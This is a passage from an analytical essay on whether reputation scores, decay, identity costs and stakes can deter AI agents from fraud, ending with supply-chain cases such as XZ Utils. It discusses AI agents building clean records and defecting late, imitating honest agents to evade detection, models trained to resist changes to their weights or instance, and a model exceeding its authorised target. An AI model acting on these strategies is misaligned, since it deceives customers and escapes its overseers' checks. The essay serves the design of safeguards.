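The experiment doesn't cover that case either. The language model made decisions during the game, but the fraudulent providers' role already required them to switch. Wang and colleagues also removed any agent that was inactive for more than five rounds, so a provider with a bad record could not sit idle until customers trusted it again.

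## Does an AI agent lose anything when its score falls?

A lower score deters cheating only if whoever chooses to cheat also suffers from the lost business. A human seller on eBay usually makes the choice and bears the loss. An AI agent's conduct depends on the developer that trained its model, the operator that runs it and writes its instructions, and the model itself, but the income normally goes to the operator. A falling score may therefore deter fraud that the operator planned but not fraud that the model chose for its own reasons.

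### What a model could value

A bad rating does not change a model's weights, the numbers set during training. The instance that did the job (the running copy of the model with its own conversation) may have ended before the rating arrives. If an agent cares about its score, that must come from the model's training or its instructions.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) shows how instructions can supply that interest. In its experiments, a language model plays a merchant instructed to maximise long-run sales. Each round, the merchant sees its star rating, its past sales and its own earlier notes. It knows that sales depend on the rating, but it has to learn from experience that false claims lower the rating. If the operator had asked it only to maximise today's sales, the same model would have had no reason to protect its rating.

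Training can also affect what a model tries to preserve. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, the running instance or its goal. The statements contained no wishes or intentions. In written scenarios, the models then became more likely to reject a change that would end what they had learned to identify with. The rejection rate rose by 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for the instance and 8 for the goal. None of the scenarios involved a trust record, and a lower score might not matter to a model that identified with its weights, as long as nobody deleted them.

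Even an agent that wants more sales loses nothing if customers ignore its record. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), GPT-5.1 played both the customers and the sellers, who knew more about what the customers needed than the customers did. In repeated play, the sellers got away with widespread fraud because the customers responded mostly to prices.

### The argument that reputation cannot work

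Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that language-model agents don't meet the conditions reputation depends on. They say an agent must persist, behave consistently, remember, lose something when punished and be unable to start over easily. Others must be able to observe its conduct and learn from its punishment. Humans roughly meet these conditions because each has one lasting body. The title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has several distinct identity states and courts have struggled to decide which of them is responsible for what.

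A new prompt can give an AI agent a different character without changing the underlying model, the operator can wipe its memory, and anyone with access can start an identical copy in seconds. Punishment doesn't change the model's weights. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail", in which an agent's context describes its punishment for past misconduct. The agent may write convincingly about the lesson it has learned, but the lesson disappears when the context resets.

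They conclude that a score is often misleading, not just imprecise, and recommend constraints and live monitoring instead. They also warn that an agent could build a record on trivial jobs within hours and then exploit it.

The argument is convincing about old evidence, since just after an operator replaces a model, even a 50-job window contains only ratings of the old one. Hu and colleagues propose "configuration binding", which would cryptographically tie an agent's identity to its model, prompt, tools and memory, and reset its reputation whenever any of these changed. This is Mittal's expiry rule, except that the operator can't hide changes. It has the same weakness if bad entries expire too, because an operator could then erase the record of a fraud by editing the prompt. The keeper would also have to decide which changes count, since an agent's memory may change with every job.

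The argument about punishment is weaker. Deterrence depends on expecting a future loss, which doesn't require a body or a painful memory. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated for nine rounds, then defected in the round it knew was the last, without any change to its weights. Likewise, the merchant can use its rating and notes to connect its present conduct with later sales. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that AI agents already adjust their plans to costs and constraints, so penalties that impede their goals should influence them whether or not they are conscious.

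Hu and colleagues accept that reputation worked in a simulation where identities persisted, configurations stayed the same and nobody manipulated the system. Their objection is therefore strongest in open markets, where operators can change identities, alter configurations and manipulate the system.

### What the operator can lose

The operator can lose something when an agent's score falls, even if the model can't. The operator collects the fees, pays for any new identity and may have money on deposit. If the operator planned the fraud, the earlier calculations of lost income apply to it directly.

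Hu and colleagues accept this reply for current services with identifiable operators, but expect it to become less useful. As agents hire other agents, a person may take the blame for actions she could neither see nor control. Some agents may have no responsible person, because another agent created them or their operator abandoned them while they were still running.

Punishing the operator also fails to deter a model that acts on aims of its own. Suppose an honest operator expects future fees worth $3,600, and its model diverts a customer's money to a purpose the operator doesn't share. The operator loses the fees, but this loss matters to the model only if it obstructs the model's purpose. The risk of losing the fees can still make the operator more careful. If better monitoring would reduce the chance of such a theft by five percentage points, the operator has reason to spend up to $180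 on it. However, a model that is waiting to defect shows few signs of it beforehand.

Arbel and colleagues compare a misbehaving AI agent to an employee who commits a crime for private reasons. Fining the employer may improve supervision, but the employee also needs a reason not to commit the crime. They propose an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. The company would hold the money and computing power that its AI managers need, and a court could take these away after misconduct. A secure digital certificate would show which company had authorised an action.

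This could give an AI system with its own aims something to lose, but only if those aims will require the company's resources in the future. It offers little protection if a single theft would achieve them. The proposal also relies on competition to remove companies whose AI managers have conflicting goals, which may take a long time.

### When theft beats honest fees

Gatta and colleagues study whoever controls the agent and keeps the proceeds, so their model fits a dishonest operator well. It fits an AI system only if the system values future fees in the same way. A record has a level and a depth, which together determine how much money customers entrust to the agent. Both run from 0 to 1 and give older evidence less weight as new evidence arrives.

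In the numerical version, an agent's business is proportional to the square root of level times depth. An agent with a level of 0.9 and a depth of 0.4 therefore gets 60% of the maximum, or $6,000 per period if the maximum is $10,000. With the baseline parameters, an honest agent earns a 6% fee on that, or $360. A thief takes 70%, or $4,200, and keeps $3,700 after paying $500 to restart.

More generally, let v be the money handled, θ the share a thief can take, f the fee rate and κ the cost of restarting. Leaving out the cost of doing good work, a theft is worth more than one period of fees when

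(θ − f)v > κ.

Here that means 0.64v > $500, so theft is more profitable once the agent handles more than about $781. Including the cost of good work would make theft even more attractive.

This comparison ignores all later income. Gatta and colleagues account for it by comparing the lifetime value of staying honest with the value of stealing and restarting. The calculation is simplest when records change so slowly that each level of business is effectively permanent. A new identity starts with a level and depth of 0.01, which brings $100 of business and $6 in fees per period.

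| Present value to the agent | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest fees under the old identity | $3,600 | $7,200 |
| Theft minus the cost of restarting | $3,700 | $3,700 |
| Later honest fees under the new identity | $54 | $114 |
| Better choice | Theft, by $154 | Honesty, by $3,386 |

The less patient agent would stay honest if it handled only $3,000, because its honest fees would be worth $1,800 and theft about $1,654. Above about $4,460, it would steal. Each extra dollar of business adds 70 cents to the value of theft but only 60 cents to the value of present and future fees, so a better record, which brings more business, makes theft more tempting. At δ = 0.95, the same dollar adds $1.20 in fees, so a better record makes honesty more attractive. An extra dollar adds equally to the value of theft and honesty when θ(1 − δ) = f, which here means a δ of about 0.914.

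This gives agents another reason to defect late. An agent may behave well while it has little to steal, then defect once its record brings in enough money. Unlike the chain-store argument, this explanation doesn't require a known last job or doubt about the agent's type. We can use the model to work out which records would make theft profitable, but not how many agents would reach them.

The simple calculation closely matches the full numerical solution when the newest evidence has a weight of 0.1%, which gives a half-life of about 690 periods. As Gatta and colleagues speed up updating by raising that weight to 1%, 10% and 20%, the boundary between honesty and theft moves further from the simple prediction. At these higher weights, a better record can increase temptation in one part of the range and reduce it in another. Their results therefore don't support a general rule that faster forgetting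 prevents theft.

### Keeping a damaged identity or starting again

An agent that steals may not need a new identity to keep getting business. Suppose the agent above gets a rating of zero for stealing, and the newest evidence has a weight of 10%. Its level falls from 0.9 to 0.81, while its depth rises from 0.40 to 0.42 because the theft also counts as an interaction. Customers who respond only to these two numbers would still give it about $5,860 of business, compared with $6,000 before the theft. Under a new identity, it would get $100.

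Gatta and colleagues prove that, for the same expectations about later income, theft is more attractive when the thief keeps more of its old reputation. In their full numerical solution, too, theft is generally profitable for fewer records if misconduct forces the agent to restart. These results compare two rules that a market might impose, but an agent that could choose would take whichever identity was worth more. To force a restart, the market therefore has to make the old identity nearly worthless, for example by getting every truster to refuse it.

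### Why cheap identities limit every penalty

If an agent can start again under a new identity, punishment can cost it at most the price of that identity plus the income it loses as a newcomer. It can escape any harsher punishment by abandoning the old identity. Registering another agent on ERC-8004 is cheap, so most of the penalty there would have to come from customers' distrust of newcomers.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, show that this distrust does harm. In their model, players are paired at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 1 if both cooperate, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 2 and leaves the other with −1. In every period, some players leave and newcomers replace them. If nobody can change names, players can punish those who misbehaved in the previous period, and nearly everyone cooperates.

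With free name changes, a defector can return as a newcomer. Established players can deter this by sometimes defecting against newcomers, who must accept this as dues. If 10% of players leave in each period and mistakes are very rare, dues reduce the average payoff from 1 to about 0.947. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better. To deter cheating, a player must lose more by starting over as a newcomer than it gains by cheating, and transferring payoff from newcomers to established players creates that difference with the smallest loss in average payoff.

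Forgetting reduces the difference. Suppose an agent's income is v times its score, newcomers start at zero, and old ratings keep a fraction m of their weight after each job. A restarted agent that does only good work is behind its old perfect score by 1 on its first job, m on its second and m² on its third. Its total loss is

v(δ + δ²m + δ³m² + …) = vδ/(1 − δm).

The table sets this beside the earlier figures for one cheat under the same name.

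| Loss at δ = 0.95 | Only the latest job counts | m = 0.5 | m = 0.9 | m = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cheat, keeping the old name | 0.95v | 0.90v | 0.66v | 0.28v |
| Restarting under a new name | 0.95v | 1.81v | 6.55v | 13.77v |

Faster forgetting increases what an agent loses from one cheat if it keeps its name, but reduces what it loses by restarting under a new one. This agent would lose 19v from permanent exclusion if it could not restart. If it can restart and a new name is free, it loses at most 6.55v at m = 0.9. Losses from restarting halve if newcomers start with a score of 0.5 instead of zero.

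A market could charge for new identities instead. Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee large enough to deter rich players from cheating may keep poor ones out. In their example, rich players value money at one hundredth of what poor players do. Cheating a cooperator gains a player 1, so the fee must exceed 100 to deter the rich. Players stay for ten periods on average, so full cooperation is worth about 10 to each, and a poor player would pay no more than that to join.

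Their preferred solution is an identifier that each person can get only once for a given market. An intermediary checks that the person hasn't had one before, but cryptography prevents it from learning which identifier belongs to whom. A person can still use an ordinary identifier, but others will distrust it.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) is more hopeful about reputation and proposes similar tools. Long-lived agents would have persistent identifiers and carry signed certificates of past work, which regulators could revoke. Temporary agents could use disposable identifiers. The paper also suggests requiring proof that a unique human is behind each account, so that one person can't claim resources under many names. A market could use the same check to stop an operator from starting again under a new name. The operator would then lose something by misconduct again, but the check would not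 reveal a change of model or give the model a reason to protect the record.

### What stakes add and what they cost

A stake is money that an operator deposits and loses if someone shows that its agent misbehaved. It raises the cost of theft even for an operator that doesn't care about future business. In Gatta and colleagues' model, the required stake is a fraction of the money the agent handles.

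The less patient agent in the earlier example handles $6,000 and would gain $154 by stealing. Suppose it must deposit 10%, or $600, and tying up that money costs it 3% per period, or $18. The value of staying honest falls from $3,600 to $3,420, but the value of theft falls further, from $3,754 to about $3,151, so the agent now stays honest.

Deterring an agent that cares only about the current period would take a much larger stake. With these parameters, the agent would have to deposit about 61% of the money it handles when business is at its maximum. An operator that plans to leave the market after one theft is close to this case.

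For each dollar added to the stake, an agent that steals loses one more dollar, while an honest agent loses the return it could have earned on that dollar in every period. If this return exceeds 1 − δ, which is 10% per period at δ = 0.9, the honest agent's total loss from the added dollar is larger than the thief's. A larger stake can then make theft more tempting for an agent with a lot of business. Even so, Gatta and colleagues show that when records change very slowly and honest work remains profitable, a larger stake never makes theft the better choice for an otherwise honest agent. Paying interest on the stake reduces its cost.

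Stakes can also reduce the quality of honest work. In Gatta and colleagues' analysis of agents that never steal, a larger stake makes future business less profitable, so agents put the same effort or less into attracting it. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft.

With a deposit, somebody has to decide when the operator should forfeit the money. Friedman and Resnick see this as a drawback compared with entry fees, which don't require an authority to judge players' conduct. Hu and colleagues accept that large deposits could make disposable identities unprofitable, though they regard this as economic regulation rather than reputation. A deposit also keeps its full value however quickly old behavior drops out of the score. But if the deposit belongs to the operator, a model with other aims may have no reason to avoid losing it.

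### Copies with separate records

Copies of one model with the same prompt and tools are likely to behave similarly, so a theft by one is evidence about the others. If each copy has its own trust record, the others' records don't show the theft. Customers who reject the thief may hire another copy from the same operator. An agent excluded for ten periods loses about 7.6v at δ = 0.95, but if the operator's other copies pick up half of the lost business, the operator loses only 3.8v.

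Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna for Betty's crime won't deter Betty. If both are satisfied whenever either succeeds, punishing only one won't deter them, because the other can still succeed. Whether copies of an AI agent should share a penalty therefore depends on whether they share goals.

Experiments by Hao and Ho suggest that training can change how models regard their copies. Models trained to identify with a goal described an identical deployment as "me" in 80% of responses, compared with fewer than 1% before training. The figure was 0% for models trained to identify with the running instance. In 95% of decisions, goal-trained models approved a proposal to shut down their current deployment and give its work to an identical one, compared with 47% before training. If these answers carry over to behaviour,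 ruining one copy's record might matter little to a model that expects another copy to continue its work.

If copies of an AI agent shared a trust record, a theft by one would affect them all, and the developer would have a stronger reason to fix a defective model. But one record for a whole model family would be too broad. Hu and colleagues cite an index of AI agents in which most products rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so thousands of operators would be penalized for another operator's instructions. A more accurate record would cover only copies that share an operator, a model version and a similar configuration. Other users of the same version could still be warned after a serious theft.

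When copies of an agent share a record, old jobs also drop out of it sooner. If 100 copies each do ten jobs a day, they fill a 50-job window in 72 minutes. A theft would then disappear from the shared score, so the window would have to be measured in days instead of jobs.

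## What does forgetting cost systems that are reliable?

A window measured in days rather than jobs stops a busy agent from pushing a theft out of its record by taking new jobs, but it also empties the record of an honest agent that seldom works. Even a busy honest agent can't show that it is exceptionally reliable, because a record that forgets never holds enough evidence. Forgetting also helps newcomers, who have less to catch up with, and it discards old evidence about an AI agent, which may describe a model that its operator has since replaced.

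### What a flawless record can prove

If a truster starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, as the Beta score's starting values do, then after n jobs without a failure, the chance that the agent's true rate is below p is p^(n + 1). After 50 such jobs, this chance is 5% when p is 0.943, so she can be 95% sure only that the agent succeeds more than about 94% of the time. After 3,000, she can be 95% sure that it succeeds more than about 99.9% of the time.

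If each entry keeps 98% of its weight each time the agent completes another job, the effective sample size never exceeds 50, so an agent with 3,000 flawless jobs gets credit for only 50.

| Weight kept per job | Half-life | Most evidence the record can hold | Success rate that a flawless record supports with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 jobs | 10 jobs | 76% |
| 0.98 | 34 jobs | 50 jobs | 94.3% |
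| 0.99 | 69 jobs | 100 jobs | 97.1% |
| 0.999 | 693 jobs | 1,000 jobs | 99.7% |
| 1 (no forgetting) | None | 3,000 after 3,000 jobs | 99.9% |

The half-lives that deter cheating tend to be short. When income was proportional to the score and a theft was worth half a job's pay, the longest half-life that worked was about 13 jobs at δ = 0.95 and 68 at δ = 0.99. Records that forget this fast can support success rates of only about 86% and 97%, respectively. Aperjis and Johari found that windows should be shorter for better sellers, which adds to the conflict because the best sellers need the longest records to prove how good they are.

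The loss matters most when failures are rare but expensive. Suppose each failure costs a customer $10,000. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time costs her an average of $100 per job in failures, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time costs her $10. The better agent has a 95% chance of completing 50 jobs without a failure, and the worse one has a 60.5% chance. If she initially thought an agent was equally likely to be either, seeing no failures in a 50-job window should raise her belief that it is the better one only from 50% to 61%. Over 3,000 jobs, the better agent would fail about 3 times and the worse one about 30, so she could easily tell them apart with a record that long.

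A short record is enough for coarser judgements, as Hui and colleagues found for eBay sellers.

### An agent that works once a week

With Cairn's half-life of three days, a rating keeps 20% of its weight after a week. An agent that gets one perfect, full-weight rating every week has total evidence of 1 + 0.198 + 0.198² + … = 1.25 just after each rating. With k = 3, its confidence is then 1.25/4.25, or 0.29, and it drops to 0.08 just before the next rating.

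By default, Cairn does not recommend agents with a confidence below 0.3, so it never recommends this one, even after years of perfect work. The agent's score moves between 0.50 and 0.56, barely above a newcomer's. The agent would need a perfect rating every 6.5 days to reach a confidence of 0.3 briefly, and one every 2.5 days to stay above it. Customers who already know the agent can still look it up by name.

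Rarely used services may be common. When Chard and colleagues tested Cairn's search function, its live data held 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources, or about 4.3 each. Even if its ratings had all arrived in the same hour at full weight, an entry with that average number would have dropped below the floor about five days later.

Exclusion can also prolong itself. Suppose an agent gets most of its customers through Cairn's recommendations and receives a perfect rating every two days, which keeps its confidence at or above 0.36. If one gap between ratings lasts longer than 3.2 days, Cairn stops recommending the agent, and most of its new customers go elsewhere. With fewer ratings, its confidence stays low. One job from another source within about the next six days would be enough for Cairn to recommend it again. After that, it would need two jobs close together. Two equally good agents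 can therefore end up with very different amounts of work because one went a few days without a rating.

### Who benefits from forgetting

Forgetting helps newcomers once they find work. Without forgetting, a newcomer needs 3,000 jobs to match the evidence behind an agent that has already done 3,000. If each entry in the record keeps 98% of its weight with every new job, a newcomer that has done 200 jobs has 98% as much evidence as any established agent can have.

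Forgetting doesn't help newcomers get their first jobs, however, and decay by time makes starting out harder. A newcomer to Cairn needs a second full-weight rating within 5.4 days of the first to reach the confidence floor. *Anduin* (2026), a reputation system that draws on payments between agents, has a similar problem, because a newly listed provider has no rating for a customer until a buyer with overlapping purchases has used it.

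Vellodi (2026), in *Ratings design and Barriers to Entry*, studies a market where customers crowd towards the best-rated firms, which then collect most of the new reviews. This discourages entry, because new and struggling firms gain most from quick feedback. Vellodi finds that the best policy in the class studied is "tenure", where the rater ignores all further reviews once a firm's rating is high enough, and the firm keeps that rating for as long as it stays in the market. Tenure lets some bad firms keep selling, but the prospect of guaranteed full sales makes entry more worthwhile, so the market has more firms and customers are better off overall.

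Quality never changes in this model, so an old review is as informative as a new one and forgetting plays no part in the result. The firms also can't choose to cheat. A tenured rating would be ideal for an agent that planned to defect late, since nothing it did after reaching that rating would lower its score. The case for tenure also depends on fixed prices. When Vellodi lets prices adjust, publishing every review is best.

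Agents that improve benefit more directly from forgetting. Suppose an agent fails on 20% of its first 1,000 jobs, and its operator then installs a model that fails on 1%. The agent's lifetime average success rate would take about 3,750 more jobs to reach 95%. A score that reduces the weight of past jobs by 2% with each new job would take 78.

### When old evidence describes a different system

Operators often replace models, sometimes because the provider retires the old one. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists five active versions of Claude Opus, with earliest retirement dates between February and September 2027. If those dates fall a year after release, as the dates in older models' names suggest, Anthropic released all five in less than eight months. It retired Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in its name. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5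 on 11 December 2026. An agent that has run on either company's service for two years has almost certainly changed models, so its lifetime average covers more than one system.

Replacing an agent's underlying model can change its behaviour a lot, for better or worse. In a test of how models handle difficult or impossible tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases when run without production safeguards, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. Bad ratings earned with Sol would make an agent that switched to Astra look worse than it is. By contrast, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, so good ratings earned with GPT-5.5 would have made an upgraded agent look safer than it was. In both cases, discounting the old ratings makes the record more accurate without punishing anyone.

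But a complete reset discards useful evidence. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared old and new versions of small open models. On one set of short programming problems, the old versions solved 121 to 296, and the new versions failed on 17 to 40 of those. So at least two thirds of the old successes carried over in every comparison. A keeper could therefore reduce the weight of a previous version's entries instead of deleting them. The remaining failures matter to customers with one particular need, because a model can improve on average and still get worse at the task they want.

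A version number doesn't reveal every change, either. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next. This is a single case, and chance variation in the model's answers could explain it. Decay by time offers some protection against unannounced changes because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing them.

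### Keeping established agents working

A long record can also make an honest agent complacent. Holmstrom's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) explains why, using the model of ability, effort and luck that Hörner and Lambert later built on. Because employers pay in advance, a manager's only reason to work hard is to look more able. Employers know this and allow for the effort they expect, but the manager still can't slacken, because they would mistake the lower output for lower ability.

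This pressure fades as the record grows. If ability never changes and employers start with no opinion of it, their best estimate is the plain average of past results, after allowing for effort. The tenth result counts for one tenth of the estimate when it arrives, and the thousandth for one thousandth. The return to an extra $1 of output therefore shrinks, just as the loss from one cheat did under a lifetime average. At δ = 0.95, the return falls from $0.91 on the tenth job to $0.02 on the thousandth, and effort eventually falls towards zero with it.

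The outcome is different if ability keeps changing at random. Old results then become less relevant, and employers' best estimate gives them exponentially decaying weights. If the estimate keeps a fraction m of its old weight after each result, the return to an extra $1 of output is the same however long the manager has worked, and it follows the earlier formula for the loss from one cheat under exponential decay. At δ = 0.95 and m = 0.9, the return is $0.66. Even slow changes in ability are enough for this, since an m of 0.9 is correct when the variance of each period's change in ability is only 1.1% of the variance of luck.

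Forgetting can have a similar effect even if ability is fixed. When customers see only a decaying score, they never become certain of an agent's ability, and each new result still affects their estimate of it. But the score is less accurate, because the best estimate of a fixed ability weights every result equally, as Hörner and Lambert point out. For an AI agent, effort might mean the computing time its operator pays for to check each answer. An operator with 10,000 good jobs on a lifetime record could stop paying for those checks and lose customers only slowly.

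The argument applies to customers who pay in advance and can leave at any time. Prat and Jovanovic (2014) find the opposite, that uncertainty about quality harms incentives, when both sides commit fully to a long-term contract. They explain that markets reward talent, whereas a contract is designed to reward effort. A company that hires an agent under such a contract would have no reason to stay uncertain about the agent's ability.

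### Ways to keep more of the evidence

Decay by jobs would solve the weekly agent's problem. If entries kept 98% of their weight after each new job, a year of weekly jobs would leave evidence worth 32.5 jobs and a confidence of 0.92 under Cairn's formula. But entries would take 34 weeks to lose half their weight. Anthropic released five versions of Opus in about that time, so the record might mostly describe older models. An idle agent would also keep its score even if its operator sold it or replaced its model.

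A keeper could instead retain decay by time but lengthen the half-life. A half-life of 8.4 days would be just enough to keep the weekly agent above Cairn's confidence floor, but it would also help defectors. At that half-life, an agent with a perfect record and ten ratings a day could cheat 84 times before its score fell to 0.5, compared with 30 times under the three-day half-life.

#### Showing confidence beside the score

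*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* argues that a record should always give both a score and a confidence. If r is the decayed good evidence and s the decayed bad evidence, it measures uncertainty as

2/(r + s + 2).

A newcomer and a researcher with 50 good and 50 bad entries both have an expected score of 0.5, but the newcomer's uncertainty is 100% and the researcher's is 2%. An agent with a perfect record but little recent work would, like the newcomer, look uncertain rather than mediocre.

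Publishing an uncertainty figure takes almost no effort, but it doesn't bring back the lost evidence. Customers still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, and a fixed floor like Cairn's leads back to exclusion. They could accept more uncertainty on small jobs. *Deliberative Curation* similarly requires newcomers to start with low-stakes topics under closer review. But a strategic agent can also build its record on small jobs. An uncertainty figure also makes a veteran returning from a long break look like a newcomer, unless the keeper also publishes the agent's lifetime job count.

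#### Keeping an archive

The keeper can let old entries fade from the score but preserve them for auditors. An auditor could then confirm that an agent had failed only three times in 3,000 jobs, or compare its recent and long-term conduct to find cycles of good and bad behaviour.

Someone has to pay the auditors and decide who may see the archive. If every customer can read it, the keeper loses the benefits of hiding old entries, including the pressure on established agents to keep working. If auditors certify long clean records, late defectors can use those certificates to gain more trust.

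Customers may also miss the warnings in an open archive. Chard and colleagues searched Cairn's stored reviews using descriptions of past tasks, and checked whether the tool or data source used for each task appeared in the top five results. Tools and sources with mostly bad ratings appeared 34% of the time, and the others 72%. Reviews of failures were less similar to the task descriptions than reviews of successes were. A customer who saw no warning could therefore wrongly conclude that a tool was safe.

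#### Testing agents again

Tests can provide evidence about an agent when customers don't. *Internet 3.0* (2025) proposes a ranking of agents in which older interactions count for less over time and outside benchmarks or certificates can set an agent's starting position. An agent with few customers could then rank well because of its test results.

The number of tests an agent needs depends on how quickly those results fade. If Cairn treated each passed test as a full-weight rating, an agent with no other work could stay above the confidence floor with three evenly spaced tests a week. If it took all its tests on one day each month, it would need more than 1,300 each time, because the results would lose almost all their weight before the next round. An agent that does one paid job a week would need two tests a week, and if a test costs as much as a job pays, it would spend twice its income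 on tests.

It makes more sense to test when the model changes, and both Anthropic and OpenAI advise customers to try a replacement on their own tasks before they switch. The tests have to cover the kinds of work the agent will do. In *Test Before You Deploy*, most problems after a change of Claude model affected structured data, while the database and login functions mostly stayed stable. One version wrote JavaScript when asked for Python. An overall success rate could hide such failures. Even thorough tests measure skill, not intentions, so they replace only part of what a long record of paid work provides.

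*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes the strictest rule. When a provider releases a new model version, a company using an affected agent must suspend it at once, discard its old behavioural baseline and reinstate it only after it passes new tests. The rule allows no exceptions for agents in the two highest tiers. If testing took three days, an agent that adopted all five Opus versions would lose 15 days of work in eight months. Under Cairn's half-life, each suspension would also halve the weight of the agent's remaining ratings, unless the keeper stopped the decay during the tests.

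## Can forgetting stop an adversary that is willing to wait?

Forgetting does not stop an agent that behaves well for years in order to commit one large theft, because its record can match an honest agent's until the theft. If it did, the disadvantage forgetting creates for reliable agents would be easier to accept. Forgetting can make the wait harder to sustain, but preventing the theft requires limits on what customers entrust to any agent, and checks that continue however good its record is.

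### Two kinds of patience

An agent that is patient in the game-theoretic sense, with a discount factor near 1, is the easiest to deter. If it earns $100 per job and its discount factor is 0.99, its future jobs are worth $9,900 to it now, so it would lose more than it gained if stealing $5,000 ended all its later business.

A patient agent can also wait for a single gain larger than everything it could still earn from its record. Suppose each job brings a 1% chance that the customer will give the agent access to $1 million. At δ = 0.99, the prospect of stealing that money is worth about $503,000 to the agent today, roughly fifty times as much as all its later fees.

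This agent must also value the future, since the same prospect is worth only about $92,000 at δ = 0.9. A high discount factor therefore makes small thefts less attractive and a long wait more attractive. The danger comes from the size of the gain within reach. An agent waiting for the million has even more reason than an ordinary patient agent to turn down $5,000, because it would lose the larger prize if caught. Its record may be unusually clean as a result.

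The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version, the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak, then pursues its own aims once nobody can stop it. Delegation Risk Framework's *Trust Dynamics Under Adversarial Pressure* discusses this in a survey of ways to build trust and exploit it. After the turn, the system no longer needs a good record, so the threat of a lower score has no effect. Unlike with defection in a known last round, trusters can't work out in advance when the turn will come.

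### Why an imitator gets the same score

A truster who sees a record h can update her belief about an agent with Bayes' rule:

odds of honesty after h = odds before × P(h | honest) / P(h | imitator).

The fraction compares how likely an honest agent and an imitator are to produce that record. If the imitation is perfect, the two are equally likely to produce any given record, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A score is calculated from the record, so it can't contain information that the record lacks, whether it uses a lifetime average, a window, exponential decay or penalties that grow with each offence.

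Forgetting can still reduce how much customers trust both agents. If a customer would entrust $50,000 to an agent with a lifetime record of 3,000 good jobs, but only $2,000 if the record showed just the last 50 jobs, the shorter record cuts the possible theft by 96%. Every honest agent also loses the larger contracts.

Forgetting can also force an imitator to keep working while it waits. Suppose an agent loses $20 on each job it does well, and 50 good jobs are enough to win large contracts. With a lifetime record, the agent can do the 50 jobs for $1,000 and then sit idle until a contract worth stealing from comes along. If the record decays so fast that the agent has to do a job every day, a two-year wait costs $14,600, and any theft worth less than that loses money.

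However, ordinary work usually earns a profit, so an imitator makes money while it waits. If honest work lost money, honest agents would leave the market too. The need to keep working deters an imitator only if good conduct costs it more than it costs an honest agent. This can happen in volunteer projects, where honest contributors enjoy the work and an attacker may have to pay someone to do it.

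Sirur and Muller, in *The Reputation Lag Attack*, suggest decay as a defence against a related attack. In their model, customers learn about an agent's conduct from one another after a delay. Each customer counts the good and bad acts she has heard about and stops dealing with the agent once the balance is bad enough. If old acts count as much as new ones, the agent's best plan is to do all its good acts first, wait for the news to spread, and then cheat as often as it can before customers find out.

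Sirur and Muller argue that a decaying score would react to such an abrupt change, but they don't prove that decay defeats the attack. Decay would weaken the agent's reputation during the pause. If news takes a week to reach everyone and ratings have Cairn's half-life of three days, good ratings lose 80% of their weight before the last customer hears of them. But the agent could keep doing good work while the news spreads. Decay would then only end a series of cheats sooner, which doesn't help against an agent that needs to cheat only once.

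### When imitation is imperfect

A record that keeps many observations can expose an imitator that doesn't quite match honest agents. Suppose honest agents fail on 1% of jobs and imitators, which make slightly less effort, fail on 2%. A truster who rejects every agent with 15 or more failures in 1,000 jobs will catch about 90% of the imitators and wrongly reject about 8% of the honest agents. If she sees only the last 50 jobs and rejects every agent with a failure, she will catch 64% of the imitators and wrongly reject 39% of the honest agents.

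Even the long record only identifies agents that fail more often, and an honest agent with a weaker model might also fail 2% of the time. An imitator could match its honest competitors' routine mistakes by running the same commercial language model with the same instructions for ordinary jobs.

Imitation may also be getting easier. Przymus and Durieux (2025) warn in *Wolves in the Repository* that language models could build false credibility with little effort by generating believable contributions to software projects. They propose crediting automated changes to the tool that made them instead of the person who submitted them. A trust record for AI agents could use a similar rule and give little or no credit for work that takes almost no effort to produce.

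### Three cases of trust gained and used

In three recent cases, software developers won people's trust with harmless work and then exploited that trust. The first two involved code that other developers build into their own software, and the third involved add-ons for web browsers.

| | XZ Utils | postmark-mcp | Five browser extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First harmless work | October 2021 | 15 September 2025 | 2018–2019 for three of them |
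| Malicious change | February 2024 | 17 September 2025 | Mid-2024 |
| Public warning | 29 March 2024 | 25 September 2025 | December 2025 |
| Time from first work to malicious change | 28 months | 2 days | About five years |
| Time from malicious change to warning | 5 weeks | 8 days | About 18 months |

These cases don't tell us how common the strategy is, because we know only about the developers who were caught.

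#### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of file-compression tools used in many Linux systems. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how a contributor using the name Jia Tan gained control of it. Jia Tan sent a small, harmless improvement in October 2021, then sent more. In spring 2022, other accounts began complaining to the founder, Lasse Collin, about slow progress and pressing him to share control. Their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, so the accounts were probably fake. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code without anyone else's approval (The Intercept, 2024).

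On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added hidden code that would have let an attacker run commands on other people's computers. A developer at Microsoft found it on 28 March while investigating why logins were using so much processing power.

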